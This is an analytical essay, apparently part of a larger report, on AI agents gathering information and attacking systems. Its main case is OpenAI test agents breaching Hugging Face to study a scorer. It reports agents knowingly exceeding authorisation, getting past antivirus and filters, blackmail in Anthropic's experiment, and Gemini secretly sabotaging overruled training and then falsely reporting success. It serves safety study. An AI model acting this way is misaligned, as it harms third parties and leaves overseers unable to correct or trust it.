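| 9 July | An agent finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the others for a login |
| 10 July | Another agent finds working logins online and posts them to the board |
| 11 July | Agents get data out of a Hugging Face server before dawn and run their own commands there by the afternoon; hundreds join in |
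| 12 July | Many agents suddenly stop, for unknown reasons, while others go deeper |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion using language models that separate real signs of trouble from daily noise. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers instead. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose system it was.

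OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company on 17 July whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an apparently unrelated alarm went off about OpenAI's own servers. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of those logins because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public what had happened.

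OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a week after it had ended, although it had seen earlier warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the shared notes and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

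The decision of 27 June is easy to understand, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so its reconnaissance looks like ordinary work. Kumar had suggested catching a dangerous system by reading the notes it keeps for itself, and the agents at OpenAI kept theirs in plain text on the company's server. But the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand what the notes meant.

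### A notebook for 1,200 agents

The main message board began on the night of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on the server and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Messages with information or ideas outnumbered questions and requests by nearly two to one.

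About ten hours after the board began, another agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a write-up of everything it had found. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and in at least one of them it asked for negative results as well. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

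Other agents improved the board. They set up mailboxes because the main list had become too long to read. They marked shared files so that others wouldn't overwrite them, and used a formal veto to object to each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Agents also took risks to gather information for the others. One agent tested whether it could force its machine to restart. When it didn't report back, the others declared the damage permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run.

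But the collaboration was often clumsy. Agents duplicated each other's work, and several made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would next restart. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent.

### Studying a check that didn't exist

The agents spent most of this effort finding out how OpenAI would score the test. Within hours (four, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation), they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have been enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI checked only the flag.

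The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of everything they had done and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to fool it.

The agents studied the scorer. Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Some therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board when scoring started. After many failures, one of these programs revealed part of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to plan better experiments.

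Hugging Face was another possible source because it hosted a restricted dataset with records of a different AI model's attempts at a similar test, which might show how such tests were scored. The agents also wanted to replace their own test's targets with easier ones, and the coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the machines that supplied those targets. Agents searched for a connection and found none.

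### How METR's investigators worked out the motive

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, which include the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. Investigators' claims about what the agents believed or wanted rely on that reasoning, which may not fully explain an agent's behaviour.

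The analysis covered 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting logins or shared infrastructure | 66 |
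| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the test's target | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

These counts barely separate the two leading motives, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. The gap was wider when the investigators tried to identify each agent's main reason. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. This division is also uncertain, because an agent might read another's attempt either to copy the solution or to see how it was scored.

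GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the sorting. The investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

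OpenAI's report interprets the attack differently, describing agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's analysis in late July, also wrote that the agents were looking for answers. METR's explanation fits the order of events better. Agents that could already calculate every flag had little use for stolen ones, and many were sure that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation may still be right about a substantial minority of the agents.

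What the agents took doesn't settle the question. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) includes an account that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. This suggests they had little interest in Hugging Face's customers, but they would have wanted those datasets under either explanation. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected many more logins than they needed to get the datasets.

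If METR is right, the attack on Hugging Face was reconnaissance. The agents broke into one company to learn how another would score them, so that they could deceive the scorer later. This reverses the usual order of the kill chain, in which reconnaissance comes before the break-in. Spies do the same when they steal a think tank's emails to learn what a government is planning.

The agents did hardly any research on people. One found a way to send email from a computer that agents had taken over, and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. In another case, an agent chose between stolen logins based on which account looked more established, because a dataset's owner would be more likely to approve it. The hackers who posed as Lynne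 Parker did something similar on a larger scale.

### Three days of preparation

The agents' information gathering resembled that of a patient, state-run campaign. They kept shared notes, divided up the work, handed it on when one of them left, and tested methods before relying on them. The SVR's officers presumably did much the same at SolarWinds.

Less than 45 hours passed between the first request for a Hugging Face login and the first data from one of its servers, whereas the SVR's preparation inside SolarWinds took 14 months. Once OpenAI's agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

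According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions over five days and labels the 1,135 on 10 July as reconnaissance. That is about 6% of the total, but the true share must be higher, because the agents also gathered information on the other days, and much of what they read and wrote left no trace at Hugging Face.

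OpenAI's report describes one episode that looks like preparation for the attack before the test started. On 26 May, agents wrote to Hugging Face and also requested access to two restricted datasets there that contained AI tests. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated project, and it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

A plan would also have had to last from May to July. An agent begins a task with no memory of what other agents did, so it would have needed written notes, and OpenAI erased those on 6 July. The agent that started the main message board didn't know about another board that agents had started five hours earlier. It asked about Hugging Face logins only after it had decided that its own task was impossible.

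The research model did carry over habits from its training, which took place during the weeks when agents were leaving each other notes and reaching the internet. In some of the training tasks, agents earned rewards for results they had reached by breaking out of bounds, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that such probing had become more frequent as the run went on. The model therefore entered the July test with practice at this kind of probing, which is different from having a plan to attack Hugging Face.

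This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues saw only one agent's record from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps. Fortune (2026) points out that the company had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later.

Notes can also keep an operation going after the agents that wrote them have stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. If nobody had removed such material, reconnaissance could have accumulated for months even though no single agent ran for more than a few days.

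### How much work was it?

We can rearrange Kumar's formula, T = W / (N × V × F), to estimate the work instead of the time. If all 1,200 agents on the message board worked throughout the 72 hours from 11 to 13 July, at human speed (V = 1) and only on the attack (F = 1), they did 1,200 × 72 = 86,400 hours of work. This is more than eight times Kumar's lower bound of 10,000 hours for a large attack, and more than the 64,000 hours he estimated for SolarWinds.

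The real number of agent-hours was certainly lower, because only about 700 of the agents took part in the attack and many stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July, about 21 hours after the first data left Hugging Face. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face, which can serve as a rough value for F.

| Assumption | Calculation | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
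| Everyone on the board, for three days | 1,200 × 72 | 86,400 |
| Only the agents that joined the attack | 700 × 72 | 50,400 |
| The same agents, until many of them stopped | 700 × 21 | 14,700 |
| The same, with 60% of their effort on Hugging Face | 700 × 21 × 0.6 | 8,820 |

The last two rows leave out the agents that carried on until 13 July, but they count agents that joined late as if they had been there from the start. The total could therefore be higher or lower than Kumar's 10,000 hours.

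None of these are hours of skilled human labour, which is what Kumar's bound measures. To convert them, we would need V, which means estimating how long experienced hackers would need for the same break-in. An agent can read a long research paper in seconds but lose an hour to a mistake that a person would notice at once.

Adding agents also helps less than adding people. All 700 attackers ran on two models, so most had the same knowledge and ideas, and many repeated a method that another agent had posted. One agent found the Hugging Face logins and, 19 hours later, the first way to get data out. Until then, the others couldn't do much with their time.

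The two operations also had different requirements. The SVR had to stay hidden for months, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI's agents often tried to get past automated checks but rarely seemed to account for human defenders, and Hugging Face removed them within three days.

The case raises doubts about Kumar's assumption that F is 0.01 for a system with a job to do. In a hacking test, F can be close to 1 without arousing suspicion, because the system's job is to hack.

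### A badly contained test, or an AI adversary?

OpenAI blames the attack on an unusual combination of circumstances, in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and read messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this view, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had failed to contain them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, gave a similar account. According to Fortune, he said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

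The agents showed no hostility towards Hugging Face and no aim beyond the test. One agent had a key that would have let it delete Hugging Face's machines, and it decided not to delete them. When agents planned a deception, the target was nearly always the scorer or another automated check.

An AI can be an adversary without being hostile if it acts against an organisation's interests. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace its passwords regardless of what the agents intended. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". It is harder to tell whether better containment would have solved the problem, or whether the same agents would do something similar wherever they had the opportunity.

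The agents' reasoning is worrying because they knew they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, but over 90% of those already established on the board took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

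Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. A system trying only to maximize its own score wouldn't do that, so "cheating on a test" doesn't fully describe what happened. But the motive may not have been loyalty, since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and many of those agents thought they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the correct flag.

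In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and controls from its commercial products. This is OpenAI's strongest evidence that the setting was to blame, but the results are preliminary, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent's discovery was enough to lead hundreds of others to join.

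The outside investigators couldn't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded examining whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

Other incidents in 2026 suggest that the problem isn't limited to one test or one company. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration suggests that the models came across these organisations by accident, without first choosing and studying them. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and refer to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government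 body that tests AI models. Agents can use such boards to pool what they learn about a system, as they did at OpenAI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that the incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a security company, were separate from its own. OpenAI's episode of 26 May involved more deliberate study. Two weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it had worked out that its task might have come from there.

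The available evidence fits agents that were trying to pass a test and were willing to do things they recognised as forbidden. Better containment would probably have prevented this attack, but it wouldn't have removed that willingness, which OpenAI's training had helped to produce.

The law wasn't written for such an attacker. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under that law. Unlike OpenAI, which had tried to keep its agents off the internet, Robert Morris released his program there on purpose. Schneier also predicts that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. On 16 July Hugging Face didn't know which country its attacker came from, or whether any person had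 ordered the attack.

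## An AI model inside its own developer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. A model could also study its own developer, for a purpose nobody gave it. It might look up when the company plans to replace it, who will decide, how the company scores its tests or which computers hold its weights. Developers already use their models as coding and research agents with access to code, experiments and staff messages, so a model might find much of this without breaking in.

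The evidence differs for three claims that are easy to confuse. There is strong evidence that models can collect such information, and fairly good evidence that they do so when some tasks invite it, for instance because they can't finish the task otherwise. There is much less evidence that models collect it over time for a later aim of their own.

### The comparison with human insiders

American government policy defines insider risk as the danger that someone will use authorised access to do harm, on purpose or not. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that AI models now pose this risk too. They write about government agencies, where models have begun to work on classified networks, but a developer's AI agents also have authorised access. Most of the rules they examined define an insider as a person, so an agency's insider programme could vet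 and monitor an analyst for years but ignore a model that reads the same files.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares AI models with human insiders in terms of personnel security, the work of checking and monitoring staff. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, and few joined to do harm. A model could arrive with a harmful tendency from its training, or acquire one while in use as people change its instructions or outsiders feed it malicious text. Employees also tend to keep old access rights when they change roles, and an agent could accumulate access similarly.

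An AI agent at a developer needs an employee's access, because it can't repair a training program without reading it, but the developer may run more agents than it has staff. A bank, by comparison, has millions of customers and limits each of them to a few actions, such as paying a bill. It has far fewer employees, so it can give them broader access and have them check each other's work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that AI agents like these combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. The phrase comes from one of them, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

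Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents and each opens 200 files a day. The security team then has four million file openings to consider each day. If one in 10,000 has nothing to do with the agent's task, 400 of them are suspicious, and the team may not be able to pick them out.

Gekker and colleagues mainly discuss agents that a human attacker directs or influences, though they say most of the same work would help if a model acted alone. The experts they consulted ranked the study of AI attacks on host systems fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors also work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers.

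### Where the comparison fails

Unlike most new employees, a model may already know something about the people and systems inside the company from reading its research papers, safety reports and press coverage during training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's models behave in one well-known test. They used two models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the test, so that neither could have read about it. Knowledge from training may be wrong, and it stops at a certain date, so a model would still have to look up next week's meetings.

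The developer may then give the model access to the rest. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, allegedly had to ask an AI tool about executives' calendars, but an agent that arranges executives' meetings already has access to them. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations use AI systems because these systems can process more data than people can, so their work involves wide access. A defender who watches for unusual searches may find none, because the model did not need to make any.

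Memory is more of a problem for the model than for an employee. An employee may remember a useful detail for months, whereas many agents start each session with no memory of the last one and depend on saved notes. The developer can read those notes, as Kumar suggested, which it can't do with an employee's memories.

A developer can also test a model with the same temptation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without the model remembering any earlier attempt, which no employer could do with a job applicant. Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model and find where it represents certain ideas, though they are still far from reading its intentions.

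A clean test result can offer limited reassurance. If a model behaves well in all of 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its misbehaviour rate in that situation still extends to about 16%. The model may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Every copy of a model shares its tendencies, so even a rare one matters. A one-in-10,000 behaviour would occur about ten times a day at a developer that runs 100,000 sessions a day.

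Other parts of the comparison with a human employee don't hold. Employers vet staff for debts, criminal friends and suspicious travel, none of which a model has. A model also can't follow someone through a locked door or read a password in a paper notebook without a person's help. An employee who steals files risks prison, but nobody knows what it would mean to hold a model accountable.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is a reasonable description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it. It's less useful for detecting the preparation, which could look very different when a model does it.

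### What a model is able to collect

In April 2026 a security specialist published *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which lists, in the style of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, what an AI agent might do to escape its developer's control. The matrix treats the agent as an intelligent insider. It assumes that the agent is highly capable and already has goals that conflict with its developer's, so it provides no evidence of how likely such an agent is.

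Each technique has a label for the evidence behind it. "Full" means agents have carried out the technique from start to finish, and "Partial" means they have done some of it. "Theoretical" means it appears in the literature only as a possibility, and "Proposed" means the author suggested it. Five entries concern gathering information. The right-hand column below is a reassessment in light of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the matrix predates.

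| What the agent does | Label in April 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works out where it is running and what is monitoring it | Partial | Still Partial, but the description needs updating |
| Finds out which tools and permissions it has | Partial | Full |
| Explores its computer through typed commands | Full | Full |
| Finds passwords and other login details | Full | Full, with better evidence |
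| Collects an organisation's code, messages and data for future use | Full | Full for collecting, unproven for an agent's own future use |

The clearest change is to the entry on tools and permissions. In April the author saw little evidence that agents could study permissions systematically. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face, which they could hardly have done without working out what each login allowed.

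The case for upgrading the first entry is weaker. The author described agents' awareness of their surroundings as inconsistent and limited. OpenAI's agents learned a lot about their test but also believed in a check that didn't exist, so "inconsistent" is still fair.

The evidence cited for all three entries that were already "Full" includes the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, in which people chose the targets and wanted the results. The July attack is better evidence of what agents do without such direction, since nobody told them to look for Hugging Face logins or download private code. But they used the stolen material for the test they were doing at the time, so the evidence for "future use" in the last entry still comes only from human attackers.

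The author warns that many of the underlying tests were at least a year old, and that researchers had often told the agent to do exactly what they were measuring. The labels therefore describe ability, which they probably understate, and don't show how often an agent would do these things unasked. A second label showing whether a person had asked for the behaviour would make the matrix much more informative.

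### Searching for a way past an obstacle

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes three tests of what agents do when something blocks their ordinary office work. Irregular set up a real computer network for a fictional firm called MegaCorp and gave the agents jobs there, with instructions that didn't mention security.

In one test, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive and the date of the handover. The only document with the answer was on MegaCorp's internal wiki, and only administrators could open it. One agent did the research, and another managed that agent with instructions not to take no for an answer. When the researcher reported that it lacked access, the manager kept demanding that it try harder. The researcher then identified the wiki's software, read its source code, found a weakness and used it to open the document.

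Another agent managed a backup server. A user asked it to download a file that was in fact malicious, and the antivirus software blocked the download. In at least one run, the agent searched the folder holding its own tools, came across an administrator's password in an unrelated file, and used it to switch off the antivirus software. In the third test, agents writing a social media post found ways to get a password past a filter meant to stop leaks. They already had the password, so this test involved hardly any information gathering.

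Both agents began searching after the system refused a request, and returned to their tasks once they found what they needed. Neither collected anything for later use. An employer would probably call the same behavior in a person overzealous and dangerous, but not espionage.

It is unclear how often this happens, because Irregular doesn't name the models or say how many times it ran each test. It says the backup agent was quite likely to refuse once the antivirus software had stepped in, and that the agents declined to publish the password in most runs of the third test. Malicious users triggered two of the three tests, so the wiki test is the best example of agents doing this without an attacker. Irregular argues that developers commonly tell agents to be creative and persistent, but it reports no version of the wiki test without such instructions, so we can't tell how much they mattered.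 Irregular also sells the kind of testing these results would encourage people to buy.

It mentions two incidents outside its own tests. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server couldn't get past a login, so it found another route to full control of the machine. In the other incident, a model collected login tokens, including one it knew belonged to a different user. Together with the July attack, these incidents are good evidence that agents look for access when they get stuck on a task.

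### Blackmail with facts from staff email

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what models do with personal information they find at work. According to The Decoder, the experiment covered 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies. Each model worked as an email agent at a simulated company, where it had access to sensitive data and could send messages without a person's approval.

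In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 threatened by email to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to do anything harmful. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of up to 96%. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints.

The rates depended heavily on the details of the scenario. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a reposted news report, gives much lower figures for models that received an adapted version: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved almost entirely harmlessly.

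The models did very little reconnaissance. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version of the experiment, in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying both the shutdown and the affair. The model only had to read the emails and connect the two facts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how models may use personal information than of how they would find it.

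Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. According to Fortune (2025), it had limited the models' choices to push them towards particular actions. But Anthropic's researchers said that models from different companies had behaved alike, which suggested a more general risk than a quirk of one company's training.

That reply is only partly convincing. If 16 models misbehave in the same scenario, we learn that the scenario works on many models, but not how often they would meet one like it. Besides being agents, the models had also learned from much of the same public text. Kutasov and colleagues later concluded that Claude had probably taken the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI usually go. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. Claude also misbehaved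 more in a related test when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name.

This explanation makes the result less like a plot, but not necessarily less dangerous, because the manager in a real company would still receive the email.

Newer Claude models do much better. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, The Jerusalem Post reports. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide the problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

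Their experiments on the older Sonnet 4 show how much the training material matters. The model initially misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which an AI advises a person facing a moral dilemma worked as well as the best temptation examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The AI in these conversations has no decision of its own to make.

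Anthropic didn't train any model released after Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the test, so the later scores are better evidence of a real improvement. They aren't conclusive, because those models may have read about the test. The results also cover only Claude.

### Gathering for a later aim

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail experiment, contains the closest simulation to a model preparing against its own developer. The experiment placed models in a fictional research team at an AI company. In the run the paper describes at length, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has supposedly worked for two months as the main research agent on a Google DeepMind project. The team plans to train a model in a way that Gemini believes will stop it from saying that it withdraws its consent. Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has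 overruled it.

Gemini read its colleagues' private messages and the team's discussions, and learned that the decision was final. It then studied the training program until it found a way to interfere. It secretly made the planned change ineffective and told the team that the run had succeeded. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in their 200 runs, but each interfered openly at least twice. Several of those ten were recent Claude models, so agents were still overriding the people they work for after the blackmail had ended.

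Lynch and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank models. They searched for scenarios that would make models fail, and adjusted this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Google.

In the simulation, Gemini used what it had learned from colleagues' messages to defeat their plans. But the researchers had written the two months of history, and Gemini read it at the start of a single session, so the simulation doesn't show a model gathering that information over time. The researchers also wrote Gemini's earlier objections, so the aim it pursued came partly from them.

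OpenAI's agents collected information over several days in July 2026, but for use in the test they were taking. Other agents later used material the first agents had left behind, so activity inside a developer could look like long preparation even if no model had a long-term aim.

To test for such an aim, researchers would have to let a model create its own history. They could give it ordinary work for several weeks, let it keep notes, and see whether it saved facts that its tasks didn't require. They would also have to see it later use those facts for something nobody had asked it to do. None of these experiments did this, so they are weak evidence both for and against the idea that models prepare like this.

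The results of such a study might still be hard to interpret. An agent might write down an executive's travel dates just because it may have to arrange another meeting. Irregular's agents began searching only after the system had refused them something, and Gemini looked for a way to interfere only after reading that its objection had failed. In both cases, an investigator could start from that point in the records. A model collecting information for later use might never run into an obstacle, and its searches could look as ordinary as the SolarWinds attackers' months of reading other people's email.
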